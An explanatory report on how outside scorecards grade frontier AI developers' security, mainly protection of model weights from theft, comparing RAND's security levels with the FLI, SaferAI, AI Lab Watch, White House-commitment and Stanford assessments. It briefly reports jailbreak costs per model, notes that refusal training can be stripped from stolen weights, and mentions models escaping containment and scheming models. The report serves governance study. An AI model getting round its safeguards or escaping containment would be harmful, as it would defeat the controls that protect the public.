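# How independent scorecards rate the security of AI developers

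## What are developer safety scorecards, and what does "security" mean in them?

A developer safety scorecard is a published comparison in which an outside group grades several companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. These developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Mistral in France. Graders score developers on individual safety indicators, such as whether a developer pays outsiders to report flaws, and combine the results into a letter grade or a percentage. Information security, which means protecting a developer's models, code and computer systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised access, is one subject among many and a small part of some scorecards. Most indicators cover other subjects, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, treatment of whistleblowers and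 lobbying.

Independent graders read what developers publish, and some also send them questionnaires. A good mark may therefore reflect what a developer says it does now or promises to do later, and only occasionally what an outsider has seen it do. Outsiders seldom see security practices directly, because a company that publishes the details of its defences also informs potential attackers.

### Model weights and what a thief gains

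A model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, are the asset most worth stealing. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, singled them out in a study of how developers could prevent theft, for which it interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the developers. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the finished weights avoids the whole cost of making the model. To run it, the thief then needs computing power, which RAND priced in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and knowledge of the network's architecture. Many engineers know the architecture, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

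The thief also escapes most of the model's safeguards, the measures that stop users from getting harmful help. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, are separate programs on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does change the weights, but anyone with a copy can remove the refusals with further training. The developer also cannot close the thief's account or recall the copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These cases involved a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

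Some developers publish their models' weights, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. For these developers, weight security concerns the models they have not released.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorts attackers by resources and skill into five categories, from hobbyists to the intelligence services of the strongest states, and defines a security level (SL) for each.

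| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | One measure RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who aim at nobody in particular | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
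| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND's threat model includes insiders only from SL3 upward, although RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It defines SL5 more weakly than the lower levels, as a system for which one could "plausibly" claim success, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Reaching that level would probably require help from the national security community, and some of the work would take years.

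RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attacker it should stop, then lists the measures its experts thought were the minimum needed to do so. A developer could take all of those measures and still fail to stop that attacker. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top of the scale ranged from "the SL3 measures will stop everyone" to "no system will ever seriously hinder the strongest states". They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND therefore says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

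RAND warns that heavy investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because each can be an independent route to the model weights. Averaging a developer's marks can hide such a gap. A developer with eight good marks and one zero still gets a decent average, even though a thief could steal the weights through the category marked zero.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

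Much of what graders know about a developer's security comes from its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what protection each requires. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of a good framework as a set of if-then pairs. If tests show that a model has reached a given level of risk, then the developer must have controls of matching strength or pause. One of Anthropic's triggers, for example, is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. RAND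 found in 2024 that developers had left the security requirements on the "then" side vague, and offered its security levels as a rough blueprint.

Safety frameworks spread after the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had signed voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, commits the signatories to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", and to explain how they would put "robust security controls" around unreleased weights.

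This is a weak security promise. Publication had a deadline, but the pledge on weights had none, and it didn't specify which attackers to stop or what level of security to reach. The signatories also reserved the right to withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They could share those details privately with governments. The exemption is reasonable, but it covers much of the information that a grader of weight security would most want.

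Compliance was partial. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with published frameworks as of December 2025, including ten of the sixteen original signatories. The missing six are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. All twelve listed developers except the South Korean company Naver address the security of weights.

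Legislators have since begun to build on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply theirs to the EU's AI Office. The Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what would count as a violation remains unclear. Vague wording in a framework therefore helps a developer legally as well as rhetorically. In a second RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared ways of enforcing security standards and expected practice to stay uneven across the industry if developers regulate themselves. Public grading is a milder form of pressure that works, if at all, through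 developers' reputations.

### The three main scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024. That edition used 42 indicators and gave Meta an F, as Tom's Guide reported in *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The index now appears twice a year. In the fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of seven experts gave letter grades to nine developers. Among other things, it recommends that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) publish a full safety framework, two years after both companies promised one in Seoul.

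SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, grades AI developers by the standards of older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It released its first ratings in October 2024, and Chow (2024) covered them for TIME in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. The scale went up to 5, with anything above 4 counted as strong, and SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that every company was still far from that level. By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to percentage scores on 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described. By then it was grading the text of safety frameworks, meaning what developers promise to do. SaferAI last updated the ratings in July 2026.

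AI Lab Watch was a one-person project that Stein-Perlman (2024) launched on 30 April 2024 and described in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation. Stein-Perlman collected actions that developers could take to make AI safer, then judged how far each developer had taken them. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* explains that Stein-Perlman later replaced the original scorecard with one redone from scratch. A notice from Stein-Perlman on the site's front page states that maintenance ended in September 2025, so the scores describe the developers as they stood then.

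These three scorecards are less independent of one another than they are of the companies they rate. The Future of Life Institute takes its safety framework indicators and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and it uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research, though its own panel assigns the grades. Agreement among the scorecards on these subjects is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than three separate assessments would be.

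### Three meanings of "security"

In a rating, "security" may mean the protection of model weights and systems, the resistance of safeguards to misuse, or the privacy of user data. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on the others, and readers can rarely tell from the headlines which one the graders assessed.

SaferAI distinguishes most clearly between protecting weights and preventing misuse. Stelling and colleagues use "containment measures" for the information security controls that prevent a model from being stolen or escaping, and "deployment measures" for the safeguards that prevent users from misusing it.

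Other raters use "security" to mean only a model's safeguards. The research nonprofit FAR.AI launched one such ranking in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable way past a model's safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. It found universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 at a cost of $58 across every field tested, and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for either model by its method would cost more than $14,000.

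That difference is large and useful, and it was measured on the models themselves, which most scorecards cannot offer. FAR.AI presents it as a minimum because the testers did not try every attack. But the prices apply only to someone who has to get past the developer's defences. A thief who copied the weights of Claude Fable 5 would not face the filters and monitors behind the $14,000 figure, and the leaderboard does not measure how hard the weights would be to copy. First place on an "AI Security Leaderboard" is therefore not a sign of well-guarded weights, though a reader could understandably take it as one.

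The same goes for a newer ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces a Safety Index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Under "cybersecurity", one of its risk areas, the index tests whether a model will help a user attack someone else's systems. The accompanying list of risks includes model theft, but only as future scope.

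The test conditions at Artificial Analysis show why theft deserves its own score. The testers reach closed models through the developer's own service, with any protections the developer has added. They run models with public weights on their own machines, without separate safety classifiers, because a motivated wrongdoer would do the same. A thief would run a stolen closed model that way too, but the index has no results for closed models without those protections.

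Privacy is also distinct from protecting model weights against theft. The Future of Life Institute's "User Privacy" indicator measures how well a company protects user data from extraction, exposure or inappropriate use by its models. Poor privacy puts customers at risk, whereas stolen weights endanger whomever the thief chooses to harm. Scorecard labels do little to distinguish the two. Artificial Analysis, for example, puts both the disclosure of personal information and the theft of models under "data protection".

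The Future of Life Institute advertises its July 2026 index as a rating of companies on "key safety and security domains". The index's indicators include user privacy and how developers protect safeguards from customers who retrain a model. The institute says it cannot assess what developers invest in guarding model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks that come with their models.

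## How did AI Lab Watch score security, and why were the scores near zero?

AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's one-person scorecard, had a separate category for security from its launch in April 2024. He scored developers on public information and weighted every criterion and category by its importance for safety and by how much the criteria could reveal about a developer. On the scorecard's front page, he described the weights and individual scores as "largely judgment calls" and added, "I endorse the words more than the numbers."

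Stein-Perlman had given up on reaching a wide public weeks before AI Lab Watch launched, and published it mainly to get feedback. Stein-Perlman wrote that a scorecard designed for attention would need criteria that more people could accept, less focus on existential risk, and a credible organisation with recognisable experts behind it. The Future of Life Institute published a scorecard close to that description seven months after the launch. AI Lab Watch kept its focus on the most extreme risks, and that focus explains how it treated security.

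### From "Security" to "Prep for extreme security"

AI Lab Watch's 2024 scorecard had a "Security" category alongside others such as deployment, training and internal governance. By July 2025, AI Lab Watch had rebuilt the scorecard and renamed the category "Prep for extreme security", with 12% of the total weight. Because the criteria were new, a developer's score could change between the two versions even if its security did not.

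A copy of AI Lab Watch that was current on 13 July 2025 shows these weights, with the best score that any of the seven developers achieved in each category:

| Category | Weight | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% (Anthropic) |
| Preventing risks from scheming models | 21% | 8% (Google DeepMind) |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% (Anthropic) |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% (Anthropic) |
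| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% (Google DeepMind) |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% (Anthropic) |
| Planning | 6% | 26% (Google DeepMind) |

Security had the lowest best score of all. Anthropic came second with 3%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek all got 0%.

These marks hardly affected the overall results. Security counted for 12% of the total, so Google DeepMind's 5% for security added 0.6 points to its overall score of 21%, and Anthropic's 3% added less than 0.4 points to its overall score of 27%. The developers would have finished in the same order without the security category. Anyone interested in security therefore needs the subscore.

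### A standard set by future need

The scores were low because AI Lab Watch set a demanding standard. It says developers should prepare to protect their weights and code "even from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions", and should be ready by the time AI massively speeds up research and development. That is close to RAND's SL5, which no developer could yet meet. Developers also had no detailed SL5 standard to build to until May 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It defines SL5 by nearly the same attackers, institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

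AI Lab Watch held developers to a level of security that nobody could reach. Stein-Perlman's argument for this starts from what a thief could do with a much stronger model. An AI Lab Watch post on AI companies' security plans considers a model that would help a developer as much as making all its employees work ten times faster. Stein-Perlman guesses that such a model would only roughly triple the overall pace of AI progress, because computing power matters more than labour. Whoever stole the model would get the same boost, so the original developer could no longer slow down to work on safety without a rival overtaking it.

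AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* treats 2027 as a plausible early date for AI that massively accelerates research. Extreme security probably requires physical changes to data centres, and after talking to security specialists, Stein-Perlman had the impression that nobody could achieve it in much less than two years without prohibitive expense. Even if a developer promised not to build a very dangerous model until its weights were secure, it might be able to build one before its security was ready, and would then have to carry on unsafely or pause while less scrupulous rivals went ahead.

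Stein-Perlman wanted developers to have "extreme security optionality", the ability to switch to extreme security quickly, rather than to operate at that level straight away, which would be costly and was not yet necessary. AI Lab Watch's illustrative figures are a switch within three months, costing up to $10 billion plus $10 billion a year and slowing research by no more than 75%. A developer that could secure its weights only by practically ending its research would not qualify. Stein-Perlman advised developers to begin with construction and other physical work, because AI should later speed up much of the rest.

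So a developer could have guarded its existing models quite well in 2025 and still scored close to zero. The difference between SL2 and SL3 is roughly whether a cybercrime syndicate can steal the weights. That matters a good deal for present models, but it barely affects a score measured against SL5. Grading developers against one another would have spread the scores out more, but it would also have hidden how far all of them fell short of the security Stein-Perlman thought they would soon need.

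The standard rests on a forecast that AI will rapidly speed up research and that a stolen model would let a rival catch up. Someone who doubts either part has little reason to accept SL5 as the measure in 2025. The scores also depend on disclosure, so a developer that was rebuilding its data centres without disclosing it would have received no credit. Stein-Perlman proposed that developers publish a roadmap, justify their security goals and release evidence with the sensitive parts removed, such as a summary by hired testers who had tried to break in. That seems reasonable, although it means the scorecard partly measured openness.

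When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt scorecard, one reader called it silly to give a score based on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. For security, a score of 100% has a fairly clear meaning, which is being ready for the strongest attackers by the time that is needed. The gap between 3% and 5% has no such clear meaning, and it doesn't show that Google DeepMind was better prepared than Anthropic. A designer of the site defended the numbers as a way to show readers where to look more closely, usually the rows where scores vary most or are unusually low or high. The security row is one of these because its scores are unusually low.

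Competition explains part of the shortfall. AI Lab Watch found that developers' published plans reached only SL3 or SL4 even for powerful AI, with the partial exception of Anthropic. SL5 slows development, so a developer that adopts it alone falls behind. Stein-Perlman concluded that developers would have to adopt it together, but that this would be difficult because a developer can't easily prove how secure it is even if it wants to, so each has reason to suspect the others of cutting corners.

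### The objection that Google's security is better

Two days after the launch, a commenter posting as Dan H objected that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic, because it had "much more experience protecting assets". In a longer critique, the same commenter said the security scores looked reversed, arguing that large technology companies have an advantage over startups because they run cloud services that have to be highly secure, and such defences take years to build.

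Stein-Perlman agreed about Google but replied that the information developers make public gives a grader little basis for objective criteria of how good their security is. The site already carried disclaimers about this in several places, including the homepage. Stein-Perlman asked for criteria that would capture what Google did well. Dan H said that Google uses YubiKeys (small hardware devices that staff need to log in), which other companies don't reliably use, but was unsure what a good checklist would look like.

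This exchange damages the 2024 security scores more than most criticism of scorecards does, because the scorecard's own author shared the critic's impression that it had missed something important. But neither of them cited evidence about how Google protects model weights in particular, and long experience in guarding cloud customers may not fully carry over to a research group whose staff need constant access to the weights. RAND asks for multifactor authentication at SL1, its lowest level, so a criterion like the YubiKey one could expose a careless developer but could not show that a careful one would stop an attack by a state.

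The rebuilt scorecard mostly avoided the problem. It asked whether a developer has a credible plan for extreme security, which outsiders can judge from published documents, whereas they can't judge the quality of its present defences that way. Google's experience counted for little under the new question, so its 5% score isn't evidence for or against what Dan H said.

### What developers claimed in August 2025

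Stein-Perlman (2025) discussed present defences separately in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay published on 27 August 2025. Until that May, AI companies had argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman observed that by August four developers had conceded that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4.

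With that concession, the case for safety came to depend on developers stopping extremists from misusing the models through the developers' services and from obtaining the weights. Stein-Perlman considered SL3 the right level of security for these models' weights, since criminals might steal and publish them. This standard is much easier to meet than the scorecard's, and it distinguished between developers far better.

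| Developer | Its claim about weight theft | Stein-Perlman's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies | Adequate if true, but the exclusion of many insiders is dubious |
| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attackers named | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 in place | Entirely credible, but apparently too weak for current models |
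| xAI | Weights safe from a motivated attacker who is not a state | Very implausible |

Anthropic's claim had a large exception, because its security standard did not cover insiders who have, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights". Stein-Perlman thought that this probably described many employees, and that the gap left the company vulnerable to many outside attackers as well as disloyal staff, since outsiders can often hack an employee's account or computer. RAND's threat model includes insiders from SL3 upward, which suggests that a standard with this exception falls short of SL3. Anthropic added the exception just before it had to meet the standard. Stein-Perlman presumed that it could not have met the earlier version, which is plausible given the timing, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

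OpenAI gave outsiders less to examine. It seemed to believe it met its own standard for models with "High" capability, but it did not say so explicitly. According to AI Lab Watch, that standard was too vague for anyone to tell whether a company was meeting it. The standard included a promise to summarise audit findings publicly, but Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI had ignored similar commitments before.

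xAI made the least believable claim. Stein-Perlman pointed out that few technology companies are secure against motivated non-state attackers, that even Google did not claim to be, and that xAI had shown no evidence about its security. On the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot. This failure involved user data, so it is only indirect evidence about how well xAI guarded its weights.

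Google DeepMind made the most modest claim of the four developers, and Stein-Perlman found it the easiest to believe. A grader who took developers at their word would have put it below xAI. A developer this cautious loses marks on any scorecard that rewards ambitious claims. The essay also shows how much difference between developers the near-zero scores had hidden. In July, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek had all received 0% for security, yet Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's defences were somewhat better than SL2 and did not believe xAI's claim.

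Extremists could also get the weights if a state or another sophisticated attacker stole them first and then sold them, published them or stored them carelessly. None of the four developers addressed this route, and Stein-Perlman wrote that they avoided discussing it. If it is realistic, defences that stop only extremists do not reliably keep the weights from extremists, and only SL5 would give assurance, even for the models of 2025. Stein-Perlman accepted that conclusion but still thought no developer should adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would then rush ahead.

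### Plans for stronger models

The same essay examined what the four developers promised about future security. Only Anthropic aimed to protect its weights from states. Its policy called for this once AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress, but left the measures for a future version. Stein-Perlman judged that without more of a plan, this amounted to "trust us". Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4, which they recommended only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI intended to write a higher standard at some point. xAI said nothing about future security.

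Three of the four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also reserved the right to apply weaker protection if competitors did not take comparable measures. OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm that a rival had gone ahead without comparable safeguards, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than that rival. Stein-Perlman expected companies to abandon their plans for strong security because of the cost.

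Anthropic later moved some way in that direction. Its old policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic now considers some of its old commitments sensible only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. AI Lab Watch never scored that revision, since Stein-Perlman had stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

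## What have academic scorings found about promises to protect model weights?

AI Lab Watch gave developers almost nothing for security because it held them to a standard that nobody could yet meet. Academic researchers have used a much easier test, whether companies can point to anything they have done to keep a promise, and the scores for protecting model weights were still very low. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight promises to the American government. The promise to protect model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and eleven companies scored 0% on it.

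### The promise and the test

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Like the later Seoul pledge, the third commitment covers proprietary and unreleased weights, but in more detail. Companies promised to limit access to people who need the weights for their jobs, to keep and use the weights in "an appropriately secure environment", and to run an insider threat programme in line with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. The commitment does not specify which attackers the companies should be able to stop, and the White House did not set up a way to check whether they kept it.

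Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two authors scored each item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That agreement rate isn't especially high, since two people guessing on yes-or-no scores would agree about half the time. The team attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

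Three of the indicators concern model weights.

| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies that got it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weight cybersecurity practices | Controls that protect the weights in particular; general cloud or computer security is not enough | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Insider threat detection program | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
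| Limiting weight-level access to relevant personnel | Access to the weights only for authorised staff whose role requires it; limits on access to data or code are not enough | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI therefore scored 67%, and Amazon and Google scored 33%. With only three indicators, each point is worth a third of a company's score, and one document can decide a point. OpenAI earned its two points by describing secure research environments and an internal service, AccessManager, that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Google earned its one point for a document about how it protects its production services, and the scorers' explanation doesn't mention weights. Google seems to have been scored more generously than Cohere, which made a similar statement that only authorised employees could reach its cloud infrastructure but got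 no points because access to infrastructure is not the same as access to weights.

The number of companies scoring zero is also slightly uncertain. Palantir gets 0% in the headline results, but an appendix gives it all three points by default because, as far as the authors know, it does not develop frontier models. Counting those points would leave ten companies on zero and raise the average score to 23%.

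Microsoft's two points and Meta's zeros rest on evidence that was already old, the statements that the companies wrote for Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had scored those statements and four other companies' at the time, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They used 42 practices that the British government recommended, and overall scores ranged from 48% for Meta to 82% for Anthropic. They called Microsoft's security controls excellent apart from a weaker commitment to securing weights, placed OpenAI's slightly below other companies', and marked Meta down for security controls, including the protection of weights.

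### Why weight security came last

The companies did much better on most of their other promises. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, for a score of 83%, while Apple satisfied four, for 13%. The average score was 52%. The table compares the average for all sixteen companies with the average for the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

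| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of AI content | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% |
| Information sharing | 50% | 83% |
| Red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) | 35% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% |
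| Model weight security | 17% | 44% |

Much of the gap comes from companies to which the promise barely applies. The researchers write that extra security around weights makes little sense for a signatory that largely doesn't develop models. Scale AI, for example, was scored on Donovan, a product for military and intelligence planning, and got 0%. But on watermarking, companies whose models produce no audio or images passed automatically. This exaggerates the gap between the top and bottom rows, although the seven companies that do produce such content still averaged 84%.

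The Forum members are a fairer test because all six build large models of their own. In the headline results, all the points for weight security went to five of them, and Meta earned none. Weight security is still the group's weakest area, but it scored only six percentage points below work on society's greatest challenges. So the poor fit explains much of the 17% average, but not why security came last.

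The promise also covered only some models. The first signatories made it for models more powerful than any then released, and later signatories for models more powerful than their own best. The researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. Salesforce's was XGen, which it had described in a 2023 technical report, so the promise may never have applied to it.

### Broken promises or missing evidence?

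A zero on any of these indicators means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a company leaving its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could fully keep its promise on weights and still score 0% if it disclosed nothing. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that full openness about defences could weaken them.

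Several of the zeros seem to reflect a lack of public evidence more than poor security. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to clients, and Salesforce sells insider threat detection, but none of the three had clearly stated that it used these services to protect its own models. Companies with that expertise probably do something to protect themselves, though the services they sell may not cover weights. Google has a reputation for good security, which even AI Lab Watch accepted, but reputation could not count towards the score. It lost the point for weight security because it had published nothing about the subject in connection with training its Gemini models.

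OpenAI's missing point for an insider-threat programme is harder to interpret. The scorers recorded no evidence of a programme, but their entry cites a 2024 article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Recruiting an investigator suggests that a programme existed or was being set up, but doesn't show that it was working by the end of the year. The study's rules also excluded press reports.

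Meta, however, had said it intended to detect insider threats but offered no evidence that it had done so. More than a year had passed since that statement, and Meta could have added a sentence confirming that the programme existed while revealing very little to a thief.

The results for outside reporting of flaws also make secrecy a less convincing excuse for low scores on weight security. A company gains nothing by hiding a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws, because people can't report to a scheme they don't know about. A zero for that commitment is therefore much better evidence that the company broke its promise than a zero for weight security. Eight companies, half of the signatories, got 0% for it, and the average was 34%. If that many failed to show that they had kept this promise, some of the zeros for weight security probably reflect inaction too.

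The need for secrecy also doesn't justify disclosing nothing, because at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators with published information. Wang and colleagues conclude that others could disclose more without harming their security. That seems right for disclosures this general, since a company can confirm that it restricts access to its weights without publishing a list of who has access.

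Both causes are probably at work, and the scores can't separate them. The scores do show that most of the signatories made a public promise and then published nothing that would let an outsider confirm any part of it. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, but the others had signed at least fifteen months before it. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, and that companies publish a report on what they have done, for instance six months after signing. They single out a page where Anthropic lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken, though they don't treat it as proof that Anthropic has met those commitments.

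### Stanford's indicator on model theft

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), avoids the ambiguity by scoring disclosure itself. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the index and the White House study, which took its method partly from the index's 2023 edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. The average was just under 41 out of 100, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14.

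The 2025 edition, published in December, was the first to include an indicator on model theft. RAND's work on securing weights was one reason for adding it. A developer earns the point by disclosing the specific steps it takes against "unauthorized copying ('theft') or unauthorized public release of the model weights", or by disclosing that it takes none. In the scoring guide's example of a passing answer, the company encrypts stored weights, watches for users who try to reconstruct them through repeated queries, and audits staff access logs every month.

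Anthropic earned the point for describing the stricter protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. They include limits on how much data can leave its systems at once, a requirement that two people approve sensitive actions, and control over what software can run on staff computers. RAND lists a hardware version of the data limits at SL4, but the graders checked only whether Anthropic had described its measures and would have given the same point for much weaker ones.

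Anthropic did not get the point for restricted access in the White House study, which used evidence from before these measures were published. A change in score between the two studies could come from better protection, fuller disclosure or a different question. Some of the measures may well have been new, but Anthropic said they built on many controls it already had.

The index also partly measures how much effort companies put into answering it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The index team prepared reports for Anthropic and the other five. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The overall score is also a poor guide to security, because theft accounts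 for one point in a hundred. IBM scored 95 on the index but had scored 0% for weight security in the White House study.

### Disclosure, promise and practice

Stanford's index awards its theft point for disclosure, so a company that admitted leaving its weights unguarded would earn it, while one that kept its excellent defences secret would not. This is sensible for a transparency index, since customers and governments need to know when weights are unguarded. The point is misleading only if a reader takes it as a mark for security.

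SaferAI grades what developers commit to in their safety frameworks, so a clear and demanding commitment can earn credit before the developer has carried it out. But in the White House study, a stated intention earned no credit. Promises are relatively easy to score because a grader can read them in full and compare them across companies, but they are also the furthest removed from what a thief would encounter.

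The White House study comes closest to scoring practice, because it required evidence that a company had acted. But that evidence was the company's own description of its actions, and a yes-or-no score does not measure how well they worked. Anthropic got the study's only point for insider threats because its security standard included an insider risk programme. A few months after the study's cut-off date, Anthropic added its exception for many insiders. A company with a programme for detecting disloyal employees gets full marks on the indicator even if it cannot promise to stop them.

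## How did the developers rank from 2024 to 2026?

Anthropic has the best overall result on every date in the table below, but it leads none of the security subscores from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch (2025). The table covers all four editions of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index. For the two latest editions, the grade in brackets is for safety frameworks, the part of the index that takes promises about security into account. A dash means no score.

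| Developer | FLI Dec 2024 | FLI July 2025 | FLI Dec 2025 | FLI July 2026 | SaferAI July 2025 | SaferAI 12-developer study | AI Lab Watch July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (C+) | C+ (B-) | 35% | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ (C+) | C (C+) | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C (C+) | C (C) | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | F | D | D (D+) | D+ (C-) | 22% | 21% | 5% |
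| xAI | D- | D | D (D+) | F (D) | 18% | 16% | 3% |
| Z.ai | D | F | D (D-) | D- (D-) | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | D- (F) | D- (D-) | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D (F) | F (F) | – | – | 1% |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (F) | – | – | – |

The letters and percentages do not convert into one another, so the table is best read down each column.

The twelve-developer study is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Its other seven developers were G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates (24%); Microsoft and Amazon (18% each); Nvidia (16%); the start-up Magic (11%); Naver (10%); and Cohere (8%). G42 ranked third, but the study discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which is a conflict of interest.

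SaferAI's ratings from October 2024 are not in the table because they used a scale up to 5 and different evidence. Google DeepMind was ahead of OpenAI in those ratings. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, after the twelve-developer study.

### Small margins and a questionnaire

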